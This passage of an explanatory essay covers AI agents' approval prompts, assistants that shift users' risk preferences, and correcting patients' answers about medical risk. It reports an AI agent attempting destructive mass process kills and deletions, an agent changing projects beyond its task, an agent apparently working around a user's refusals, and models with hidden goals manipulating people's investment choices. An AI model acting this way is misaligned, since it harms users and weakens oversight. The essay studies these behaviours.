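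But this does not describe everyone. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy compensated with extra safeguards, and these developers approved more actions without close review. Even among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Reading the code afterwards would not reveal that a command had exposed a password or deleted something elsewhere.

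Approval settings also depend on what developers believe about the agent and the consequences of its mistakes. When developers were asked in the survey what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, and 19% mentioned being able to undo or contain mistakes. A better agent or a backup could therefore change these developers' settings without changing their risk preference. However, knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people check more. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much each person used agents.

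An agent could distinguish some of these reasons by telling the user its error rate and what an error might destroy, then offering the choice of settings again at the start of a session, when the user is fresh. If the user still chose automatic approval, that would be much better evidence of a risk preference than switching to it after the fiftieth prompt.

### When to ask about a single action

An agent does not need a complete account of the user's preferences to decide whether to ask about one action. It can compare the expected loss from guessing wrongly with the cost of interrupting, and ask when

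p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the user would not want the action, L is the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and c is the burden the question puts on the user. Suppose p is 2% for each of two actions, and answering a question takes the user half a minute. The first action edits a file whose earlier version the software has saved, and the second permanently deletes the only copy of a week's work.

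| | Reversible edit | Irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is unwanted | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if it is | 2 minutes to undo it | 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes |
| Expected loss | 0.04 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Decision | Act | Ask |
| Chance of error above which the agent should ask | 25% | 0.02% |

The agent is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so a rule based only on its confidence would treat them alike.

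This calculation assumes that the user is risk neutral, but that hardly affects either decision. The agent should ask before the edit only if the user treats the 2% chance of a mistake as if it were 25% or more, and it should ask before the deletion unless the user treats that chance as less than 0.02%. Risk preference matters more when the harm from a mistake falls between these two cases. If a mistake would take 20 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, and the agent should act without asking a risk-neutral user. If a cautious user treats the 2% chance as 4%, the weighted loss is 0.8 minutes and the agent should ask.

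The rule also assumes that the user reads the question. If the user catches only a fraction d of the unwanted actions, asking is worthwhile when d × p × L > c. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking about the deletion still saves an average of 6.5 minutes. For a mistake that would waste three hours, the average saving falls from 3.6 minutes to 0.49, slightly less than the time the question takes. Unnecessary questions therefore waste time and also use up the attention users need for important ones.

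The agent can often avoid the question by reducing L. If it moves the week's work to a recovery folder instead of erasing it, a wrong guess takes a couple of minutes to undo, so the agent can go ahead.

### Whether permission extends to new actions

Suppose a user has approved 200 edits and none has turned out to be unwanted. One simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next edit is unwanted at 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. This is a good reason for the agent to stop asking about edits, but it is little guide to deletions, which the user has never had to judge. Even if the same 0.5% applied, the expected loss from deleting the week's work would be 12 minutes, and the agent should still ask. By the same estimate, the user would have to approve about 4,800 such deletions, with none unwanted, before the expected loss fell below the half minute it takes to ask. The 200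 approvals are also weaker evidence that the edits were wanted if the user didn't read them.

A reasonable argument for reading permission more broadly is that people delegate a task because they don't want to foresee every step, and an agent that stops at each unfamiliar one brings back the prompts they were trying to escape. The rule meets much of this objection, because a small chance of error matters only when the possible loss is large. Novelty raises p, but the agent can still go ahead with a new kind of edit that takes two minutes to undo, unless the chance of error is 25% or more.

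The August announcement describes an incident inside Anthropic that shows how a familiar kind of action can become dangerous. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on shared computers. It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors while they were training AI models. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran. Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for or approved earlier. But stopping a process is routine in such work, and a user could easily have approved it in advance while thinking of one stuck program.

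The scope of a permission should therefore depend on what an action affects as well as on its type. Under Claude Code's current rules, auto mode by default lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created in the same session, but blocks commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. An approval in conversation normally covers one action, and the user must name what makes that action dangerous. For example, a user who tells Claude it can "force-push", which can overwrite colleagues' work, must also name the branch of the project.

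An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its permissions. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent with access to a whole workspace had changed other projects as well as the one it was asked to change. The developer's request was better evidence of what they wanted than the technical permission they had given the agent.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that assistants keep track of why they are uncertain. A home assistant might be equally confident in two predictions, one based on the user's repeated choices in the same situation and the other on what most people do. It could adjust the lights itself in the first case and only suggest the change in the second. If a user has often made different choices in the same situation, further questions may not help, because the user may have no fixed preference. The assistant could then pick the most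 reversible option and ask only when the consequences are serious. A computer agent that kept track of why it was uncertain would not assume that 200 approved edits show what the user wants deleted.

The proposal is untested, and it is weakest when an agent is confident but wrong. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that Claude stops at the right moments. In the near miss, a separate model intervened. An agent needs a limit on irreversible actions that applies no matter how confident it is.

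Agents should interpret refusals more broadly than permissions. Another developer, while fixing a program with an agent, refused several of its requests. The agent then stopped asking and tried another way to fix the program, and the developer could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals. "No" may rule out one command or the whole approach, and an agent that wrongly assumes the broader meaning usually only has to ask one more question. A refusal also has to remain in effect. Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose a boundary stated in conversation when the software condenses a long session, whereas a blocking rule in the settings stays in force.

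## An assistant that can change the risk preference it serves

In the earlier cases, a person's risk preference stayed the same or changed because of outside events such as a financial crisis, and the system had to track it. An assistant that talks to a client about money every week may also change that preference. If it does, and the client then asks for more risk, an assistant that agrees is acting on a wish it helped create. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally and compare eight standards for what such an assistant should do.

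### The model

Researchers usually describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot represent a client who changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, allows the person to change too.

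| Symbol | Meaning | For an investment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | The client's savings and current plan |
| Θ | Possible states of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions | Cautious or bold |
| A | Actions open to the system | Choose a plan, and encourage boldness or say nothing |
| T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | Chance that action a leads from state s and mind θ to s′ and θ′ | Chance that encouragement makes a cautious client bold |
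| R_θ(s, a, s′) | Score that a person with mind θ gives to a step | How much a cautious or a bold client likes each plan |

A cautious client can judge a year in which they would be bold, so each step has one score under each risk preference the client could have. Someone has to decide which scores count.

Carroll and colleagues measure an assistant's influence by comparing it with an assistant that does nothing. A client becoming bolder counts as the assistant's influence if the assistant's actions altered the chances of that happening, but not if the client would have become bolder anyway.

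### One client, two selves

Suppose a cautious client gives each half-year on a safe plan a score of 6 and each half-year on a risky plan a score of 3. After half a year of encouragement, the client becomes bold, stays bold, and scores the safe plan 4 and the risky plan 9. The assistant manages the money for four half-years. The table shows the total scores given by the client's first self, by their last self, and by whichever self exists at the start of each half-year.

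| What the assistant does | First self | Last self | Self at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan throughout, no encouragement | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Risky plan throughout, no encouragement | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Encourages during the first half-year on the safe plan, then switches to the risky plan | 15 | 31 | 33 |
| Encourages during the first half-year, risky plan throughout | 12 | 36 | 30 |

The assistant's best policy depends on which self's preferences are used to judge it. For the first self, the assistant should keep the safe plan and say nothing. For the self at each moment, it should encourage boldness and switch plans once the client has changed. For the last self, it should choose the risky plan from the start. The last self's total does not depend on when the change happens, so the assistant could run the risky plan against the client's wishes for a year and a half, persuade them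 to prefer it in the final half-year, and still score 36.

Encouragement carries no penalty in this example, but adding one only delays the result. Suppose the client hated being pushed and scored the first half-year −10 instead of 6. If the client's self at the time scores each half-year, encouragement would lose over six half-years (35 against 36) but win over seven (44 against 42). Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two possible selves and a permanent change. If the changed self's average score is higher in the long run, the best policy over a long enough period is to change the person.

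Both standards that favour encouragement compare one self's scores with another's, which makes sense only if a point means the same to both. A client's choices cannot show whether it does. A bold client whose scores were 2 and 4.5 instead of 4 and 9 would make exactly the same choices, but no encouraging policy would then beat leaving the client alone under either standard. If each self's worst plan counted as 0 and their best as 1, the best encouraging policy would tie with leaving the client alone. The case for encouragement therefore depends on assuming that bold clients like their plan more than cautious clients like theirs.

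### The eight standards

| Standard | Whose scores count | What happens to the cautious client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Encouragement, then the risky plan | Rewards changing people into selves that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last self | Encouragement and the risky plan from the start | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The first self | Safe plan | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
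| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the assistant | Safe plan | Gives no credit for helping someone change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how the person changes | Safe plan | Often leaves little for the assistant to do |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Safe plan | Permits influence that pays off at once, and rules out planning |
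| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers the right one | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Safe plan | Often permits only inaction |

Most of these standards protect the cautious client, but they do worse in other cases. Suppose a client is bold when they sign up and becomes cautious after having a child. Under initial reward, the assistant keeps the risky plan, and if the plan needs the client's cooperation, it has a reason to persuade them to be bold again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodically retraining the assistant may not help, because a client it has kept bold will ask for risk again.

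An assistant that optimizes initial reward can also move a person away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original preferences motivates him to write and keeps him writing even after he becomes miserable. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Myopic reward fails for clickbait, which people enjoy at first but later resent.

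ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. A policy π qualifies only if

expected total under R_θ with π ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ in Θ

The assistant picks a qualifying policy only if no other qualifying policy is better for some selves and worse for none. For the investment client, inaction means staying on the safe plan. The first self loses 3 points for each half-year of the risky plan, so no policy that uses that plan qualifies. If a mixed plan scored 7 with the cautious self and 6 with the bold self, both would prefer it to the safe plan, and the assistant could adopt it.

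The veto protects the client from being talked into gambling, but it can also prevent useful help. A client who keeps all their savings in cash out of fear might later be very glad that someone talked them out of it. But if the client, while still afraid, would rate that help below being left alone, the assistant must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every standard they examined either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They still hope that assistants can make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect standard, since people help one another without one.

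The more permissive standards resemble methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can resemble final reward, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them. These comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, but they suggest an assistant could learn to make its users more willing to take risks without anyone intending it.

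### Why the scores do not settle the question

Two of the paper's examples have identical mathematics. In one, a system shows Bob conspiracy theories he does not want to see, until he believes them and wants more. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana off the sofa when she is tired and wants to be left alone, and she is later glad of it. Many people would object to the first and approve of the second, but no standard that uses only the scores and the odds can treat them differently. The investment client's scores could likewise describe either a nervous saver who has learned to sit through a crash or a sensible one whom an assistant has talked into gambling.

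Carroll and colleagues argue that real-time reward can't be defended by assuming the first self would score a really bad change low enough to prevent it. The other self could raise its own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. They also say that a single reward function that takes the person's state of mind as an input would not solve the problem, because a designer would still have to decide which self's judgement the function should reflect.

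*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always qualifies. The paper accepts that assistants will influence people and proposes limits on how they do so. An assistant should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should endorse the result on reflection. Both the total shift in the person's preferences and the shift at each step should be capped.

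The second limit gives the investment client little protection, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's final preferences, and the bold client is delighted with the risky plan. Most of the protection would have to come from the budget. It limits how far the assistant can move someone in any direction, good or bad, so a budget small enough to prevent the gambling would also limit the help for the nervous saver. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and leave the sizes of the limits open.

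### Averaging over past, present and future selves

People face the same problem when they choose for themselves. In a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety for an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but expects to have lost his taste for excitement and risk by then, so serving only his present self would waste the money.

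Pettigrew proposes valuing each outcome by a weighted average of how the person's past, present and future selves value it. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account, he argues that future selves count because the decision affects them, and that past selves may count because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

For the investment client, let w be the weight on the future self and 1 − w the weight on the present one. If the assistant leaves the client alone on the safe plan, both selves are cautious and the average is 6. If the client becomes bold and gets the risky plan, the average is

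3 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 3 + 6w

The risky plan's weighted average exceeds the safe plan's 6 only if the future self has more than half the weight. If a cautious past self, the cautious present self and the bold future self each have a third of the weight, the risky plan averages 5, so the safe plan scores higher.

Critics doubt that anyone can apply the method. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know in advance how they will value an experience that transforms them. Carroll and colleagues ask how to choose the weights, and point out that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make a plan and then abandon it. They also suspect that the method counts the same preference twice, because a cautious client's low score for the risky plan may already reflect how little the client wants to become a bold investor.

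Pettigrew's theory also leaves sensitivity to risk for future work. Buchak's theory represents this sensitivity as the weight a person gives to the chance of a good outcome. If encouragement changes that weight for a client, averaging utilities will miss the change. Pettigrew's theory also concerns a person deciding about their own life, whereas an assistant that used it would be deciding whether to create a future self of the client whose approval would then count in the assistant's favour.

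Carroll and colleagues describe a stricter test that Pettigrew has since proposed, under which a nudge is acceptable if the person would judge it beneficial both before and after it. Encouraging the cautious client fails this test because the client would object beforehand.

### Whether AI advice changes how much risk people take

The closest experiment is in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, some of whom did an investing task. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read information cards, and divided the money again. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one of the funds, and the cards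 also favoured one fund.

The conversations had more effect than the cards. Participants who already leaned towards the favoured fund were more likely to move further in that direction, and those who leaned the other way were more likely to switch sides. They were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy.

Half of the conversations used a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. The other half used a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people switched sides or staked the bonus. Banning manipulative techniques would therefore not remove an assistant's influence over how people invest.

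It is less clear that anyone's risk preference changed. The researchers asked participants for the most profitable division over five years, so someone could move money to the risky fund because the model had convinced them it would grow faster, without becoming more willing to accept uncertainty. Staking the bonus also made sense for anyone who had become more confident in their strategy. The published comparisons combine arguments for the steady fund with arguments for the risky one, so they do not show whether it is easier to make people bolder or more cautious. The funds were invented, and each person had only one conversation.

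Advice from a model without a hidden goal may have less effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied charitable giving, which involves generosity more than risk. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would donate if they won. Those who had discussed it with ChatGPT planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

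When the researchers in that experiment asked the model directly how it would divide the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model had adapted to the person it was talking to. Tests of a model's own choices between gambles may therefore poorly predict which way it will push a client when giving financial advice.

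No experiment seems to have measured whether months of AI advice change people's willingness to take risks. Earlier research on AI persuasion focused mainly on public policy, as Akbulut and colleagues note, and opinions about policy are different from risk preferences.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, treat gradual influence as a hypothesis that needs testing, and add that not every change in a user is harmful. They also point out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. An assistant that learns from choices could therefore encourage a client, observe bolder choices, and record them as evidence of what the client wanted all along.

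### Informing and steering

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which has an open goal and gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar rule in a text for training models. The rule allows evidence, demonstration and argument but forbids undisclosed nudging towards a conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that helping users put into words something they already cared about, or correcting a factual mistake behind their view, does not count as distorting their values.

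By these criteria, an assistant may correct a client who thinks stocks halve in value every other year. The client may then buy more stocks without any change in risk preference. Choosing which true facts to present is harder to classify. An assistant could tell one client a fund's average return and another its worst year, making the first more willing to invest and the second less, without saying anything false. A firm that earns higher fees on risky funds has a reason to let this happen. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own ends while appearing to serve them.

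As with the bank clients, asking a client about a gamble with stated odds can help show whether a conversation has changed their beliefs or their risk preference, but a single answer is too noisy to be sure.

A service with many clients can average out the noise. It could choose some clients at random, give them the same facts without any encouragement, and compare the two groups' answers after a year. A crash or a recovery would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them would be the effect of the encouragement. This would apply the paper's definition of influence, with the unencouraged group standing in for inaction. The comparison would show an average drift towards boldness, but not which clients had drifted or whether they were better off.

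The assistant can also ask clients in advance whether they want to change. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness but would like to value it slightly less, and is deciding whether to spend more time with a friend who seems to have the right balance. A cautious client might want to become less afraid of losses. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such a wish directly, because it scores what happens and not changes in the person. A client who has asked for encouragement can also say how far it should go. The assistant can keep the client's original answers and later show how much the client has changed.

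## Correcting patients' answers before acting on them

An assistant can also depart from a person's wishes without changing them, if it decides that the person's answers are distorted and acts on a corrected version. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed formulas for correcting answers about risk. In medicine, the correction can be large enough to lead to recommending a treatment that the patient refused.

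### The standard gamble

In the usual question, called the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with their illness for the rest of their life and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. The interviewer varies p until the patient finds the two options equally good.

If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, the treatment's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The chance the patient names is therefore also the utility of living with the illness, so a patient who says 90% gives it a utility of 0.90.

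That number is the lowest chance of success at which the patient should accept a treatment that might kill them. It also measures how bad the illness is. At 0.90, ten years with the illness count as nine healthy years, so a safe cure lasting ten years is worth one extra healthy year. Health economists use such figures to compare the benefits of treatments with their costs.

Both uses assume that patients answer as expected utility theory requires, but there is good evidence that they don't. An interviewer can ask what probability would make a gamble as good as a certain outcome, or fix the odds and ask which certain outcome would be as good as the gamble. The two versions should give the same utilities. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports that earlier research found systematically higher utilities when patients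 were asked for a probability.

### Removing probability weighting and loss aversion

The 2001 proposal uses prospect theory to describe how people answer, and keeps expected utility theory as the standard for what they should do. The illness is the fixed option in the standard gamble, so patients probably take it as their reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U, where U is the true utility of the illness, and death is a loss of U. The patient finds the options equal when the weighted gain matches the weighted loss:

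w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the probability weights for gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, give this formula and fill it in with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, which are a γ of 0.61 for gains, a γ of 0.69 for losses, and a λ of 2.25. For an answer of 90%, the chance of full health gets a weight of 0.712 and the 10% chance of death a weight of 0.170. Loss aversion raises the second figure to 0.383, so

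U = 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383) = 0.65

The two distortions contribute about equally. Correcting for loss aversion alone would give 0.80, and correcting for probability weighting alone would give 0.81.

Patients may have a different reference point. If they compare every outcome with death, every outcome is a gain and U = w⁺(p). If they compare every outcome with full health, every outcome is a loss and U = 1 − w⁻(1 − p). The table shows how much the choice of reference point matters.

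| Patient's answer | Corrected, illness as reference point | Corrected, all gains | Corrected, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Suppose an operation has a 75% chance of restoring full health and a 25% chance of causing death. A patient who answered 90% has in effect refused it, because they would accept at most a 10% chance of death. A system using the corrected figure of 65% would recommend it. The correction also makes the illness look worse. A safe cure lasting ten years would be worth three and a half healthy years instead of one, so the system would spend more of a health budget on it.

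This second use is easier to defend because the patient was never asked what a safe cure is worth. Somebody has to infer that from an answer about risk, and removing the effects of risk is a reasonable step. In the case of the operation, the patient has already answered almost exactly the question the system has to decide, and the system overrules that answer.

### How reliable the corrected figure is

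The best evidence for the correction comes from an experiment in which Bleichrodt and colleagues found that it removed the discrepancy between the two versions of the question. This suggests that prospect theory describes the distortions fairly well, but it doesn't show that patients would want anyone to act on the corrected figure.

Van Osch and colleagues compared corrected answers with those from the time trade-off, a method that involves no risk. Respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as the rest of their life with the illness. Someone with 20 years left who considers 18 healthy years just as good gives the illness a utility of 0.90. In the study, 45 healthy people answered both kinds of question about six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis.

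Uncorrected standard gambles gave the highest utilities. The correction that treats illness as the reference point gave the lowest, well below those from the time trade-off, while the all-gains correction came closest to the time trade-off. The researchers nevertheless favour the lowest figures, because they think the time trade-off figures are themselves too high. People dislike giving up years they already expect to have, and when they answer in years, they focus more on length of life and less on health. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, had also argued that violations of expected utility theory bias both methods.

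That argument is plausible, but it uses prospect theory to explain away a result that does not fit the preferred correction. Nobody can observe the true utility, so the data cannot show whether 0.71 or 0.65 is the better correction for an answer of 90%.

The borrowed parameters are a bigger problem for an individual patient, because they are medians from students choosing between gambles over money. An answer of 0.90 should be corrected to 0.81 if the patient weights probabilities like those students but has no loss aversion, and left unchanged if the patient follows expected utility theory. One answer is not enough to tell which kind of patient gave it. Van Osch and colleagues say that individual estimates should be used where they exist, but that they are hard to obtain. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, complain that much research assumes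 values from earlier studies. Measuring each patient's parameters would help only if the measurements were good, and responses to lottery tasks are very noisy.

A system could instead ask a question that distorts answers less. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2005) asked 65 economics students in Murcia five types of question about health. Prospect theory explained the answers better than expected utility theory when one option was certain. When both options were risky, expected utility theory did just as well. One question of this second kind compares a 35% chance of living with the illness to a chance r of full health, with death as the other outcome in both cases. A patient who finds the two options equally good at r = 25% gives the illness a utility of 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71, with no correction needed. But few patients ever face a choice like this, so some may find it hard to take seriously.

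### Which departures are mistakes

Some choices are mistakes by almost anyone's standard. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, though we can safely assume they would rather pay less. A patient who misread the survival figures and chose the worse of two hospitals for the same operation would be making a similar mistake, and would presumably be grateful to hear about it.

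Departures from expected utility theory are different, because people do not reliably give them up when they have a chance to think again. In *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*, Wakker summarises a 2016 experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt, Liu and himself that compared group and individual decisions. Discussion helped groups avoid options that were plainly worse than another, with lower chances of good prizes, but it had almost no effect on Allais choices. Deciding by vote even moved the results further from expected utility theory. If a mistake is something people drop once others point it out, the Allais pattern is mostly not a mistake.

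The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, is the best-known exception. He made the usual Allais choices when he first saw the problem, then rewrote the four gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Ticket drawn | First choice: safe option | First choice: gamble | Second choice: smaller prize | Second choice: larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
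| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, so Savage ignored them. On the other eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage then asked himself whether he would exchange a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, found that he would not, and changed his second choice to match. He wrote that he had "corrected an error".

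Infante and colleagues reply that the table shows the two choices conflict with Savage's axioms, but not which choice is wrong. Savage decided which to change by using his answer to a third question, which he happened to trust more. Someone else could decide that the larger prize was worth the risk and change the first choice instead. Or they could reject the axioms and keep both choices, because the first offers a guarantee and the second does not.

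### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Correcting a patient's answer assumes that a consistent preference lies behind it. Infante and colleagues call such correction preference purification, and argue that it models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychology. Economists have described the flaws in detail, but have not explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

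Their main example is Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner's choice could still depend on which food is at the front. Even for someone who knows everything about both foods, the pleasure of cake and the healthiness of fruit may not settle which to choose. In that case, SuperReasoner would still feel drawn to the food at the front and would break no rule of reasoning by taking it, so removing all of Joe's limitations would not reveal a fixed preference.

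A patient could be in the same position. They may know exactly what arthritis and the operation involve and still answer differently depending on whether they think of the illness as their normal state or as a loss of health. The difference shows that the wording affected their answers, but not that they have a third answer unaffected by wording.

They also ask what mistake probability weighting involves. A patient who has just heard that the operation kills 10% of people will say, if asked, that it kills 10%. The patient's *choices* look like those of an expected utility maximiser who believes the odds are different, but nobody has shown that patients calculate expected utilities with the wrong probabilities.

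This objection is strong against the claim that 0.65 is what the patient really wants, but weaker against using 0.65 when nothing better is available. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a doctor may adjust inconsistent answers to fit a workable model, provided the doctor does not claim to have discovered and corrected the patient's errors. They call this regularisation. They also quote the admission in the 2001 paper that the existence of true preferences is controversial, and that its assumptions are for cases where someone must decide from "quick and dirty data".

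Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without an inner agent. Beck relies on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of what process produced them. This answers the psychological objection, but a system would still have to choose how to make the attitudes fit. It could reconcile a patient's two conflicting answers by lowering one, raising the other, or moving both.

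### Correcting only part of the answer

The correction removes both loss aversion and probability weighting, but the case for removing loss aversion is stronger. Loss aversion depends on the reference point, which wording alone can shift, as in the epidemic experiment. Few people would defend wanting an operation when told how many patients survive but refusing the same operation when told how many die. Probability weighting is easier to defend, since it can be rational under Buchak's theory.

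Suppose the system treats the patient's weighting of gains as a legitimate risk preference. It still estimates the utility of the illness at 0.65, but values the operation as the patient would, at w⁺(p) instead of p. The operation is worth having when w⁺(p) is above 0.65, which requires a chance of success of about 85%. A system that treated loss aversion but not probability weighting as legitimate would require 81%.

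| What the system treats as a mistake | Chance of success needed | Recommend the 75% operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | No |
| Loss aversion | 85% | No |
| Probability weighting | 81% | No |
| Both | 65% | Yes |

A system would therefore recommend this operation only if it rejected both parts of the patient's caution. The numbers depend on the median parameters, but the same calculation applies to an investor or a driver. Before correcting someone's risk preference, a designer should work out which part of the correction changes the decision and whether they could justify that part to the person.

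### Discarding only confused choices

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to use inconsistent choices without guessing at a true preference. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. Bernheim later explained that this criterion defines welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or any goals behind the choice.

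Suppose a patient's answers to three versions of the standard gamble put the lowest acceptable chance of success at 70%, 85% and 90%. All three answers favour an operation with a 95% chance of success and reject one with a 60% chance. They conflict about operations with chances between 70% and 90%, including the 75% operation, so the rule gives no recommendation on it.

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, which can narrow the gap. According to Infante and colleagues, an analyst may set aside a choice made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their decision. If the patient was heavily sedated when they gave the 70% answer, setting that answer aside leaves two that both reject the 75% operation, but if they were sedated when they gave the 90% answer, the conflict remains.

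This approach suits an AI system better than a formula does, because the system can check the facts that justify discarding an answer, and the patient can dispute them. For example, the patient may have taken a sedative, answered in four seconds, or later asked what "full health" meant. The system should not be able to discard an answer merely for being cautious. A designer who counted loss aversion as impaired processing would, in effect, be making the full correction.

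The rule also doesn't help someone who has to decide about the 75% operation today. If the patient is awake, whoever is deciding can simply ask them.

### Showing patients the conflict

The 2001 proposal was to use the corrected figures as a fallback when interactive sessions to deal with the biases are not possible. Infante and colleagues describe such sessions as face-to-face interviews in which a client reconsiders inconsistent choices. In 2001 these took an interviewer's time. An AI assistant can hold the same conversation at almost no cost, so it has much less reason to correct a patient's answers by formula when the patient is able to discuss them.

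The assistant could tell the patient that one of their answers implies they would want at least a 90% chance of success, that another implies 70%, and that the operation offers 75%. It could then give both figures: of 100 people who have the operation, 75 recover and 25 die. The patient may realise they misunderstood a question, settle on a figure in between, or say that both answers felt right and they would rather not risk the operation.

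How the assistant presents the conflict will affect how the patient resolves it. Savage's table favours expected utility theory because it draws attention to the tickets on which the options differ. A table that drew attention to the guaranteed prize would do the opposite, so the assistant should show both to learn the patient's own view. It also has to query overly cautious and overly risky answers by the same standard. If it queried only the answers that were more cautious than its formula, it would push patients towards operations, even if each conversation was fair.

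The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, also distinguish rational persuasion from exploiting flaws in how people decide. Hausman supports purifying preferences to measure welfare, but has serious reservations about using the same psychology to steer people. An assistant could follow that distinction by using a corrected figure to choose what to ask the patient, then acting on the patient's considered answer.

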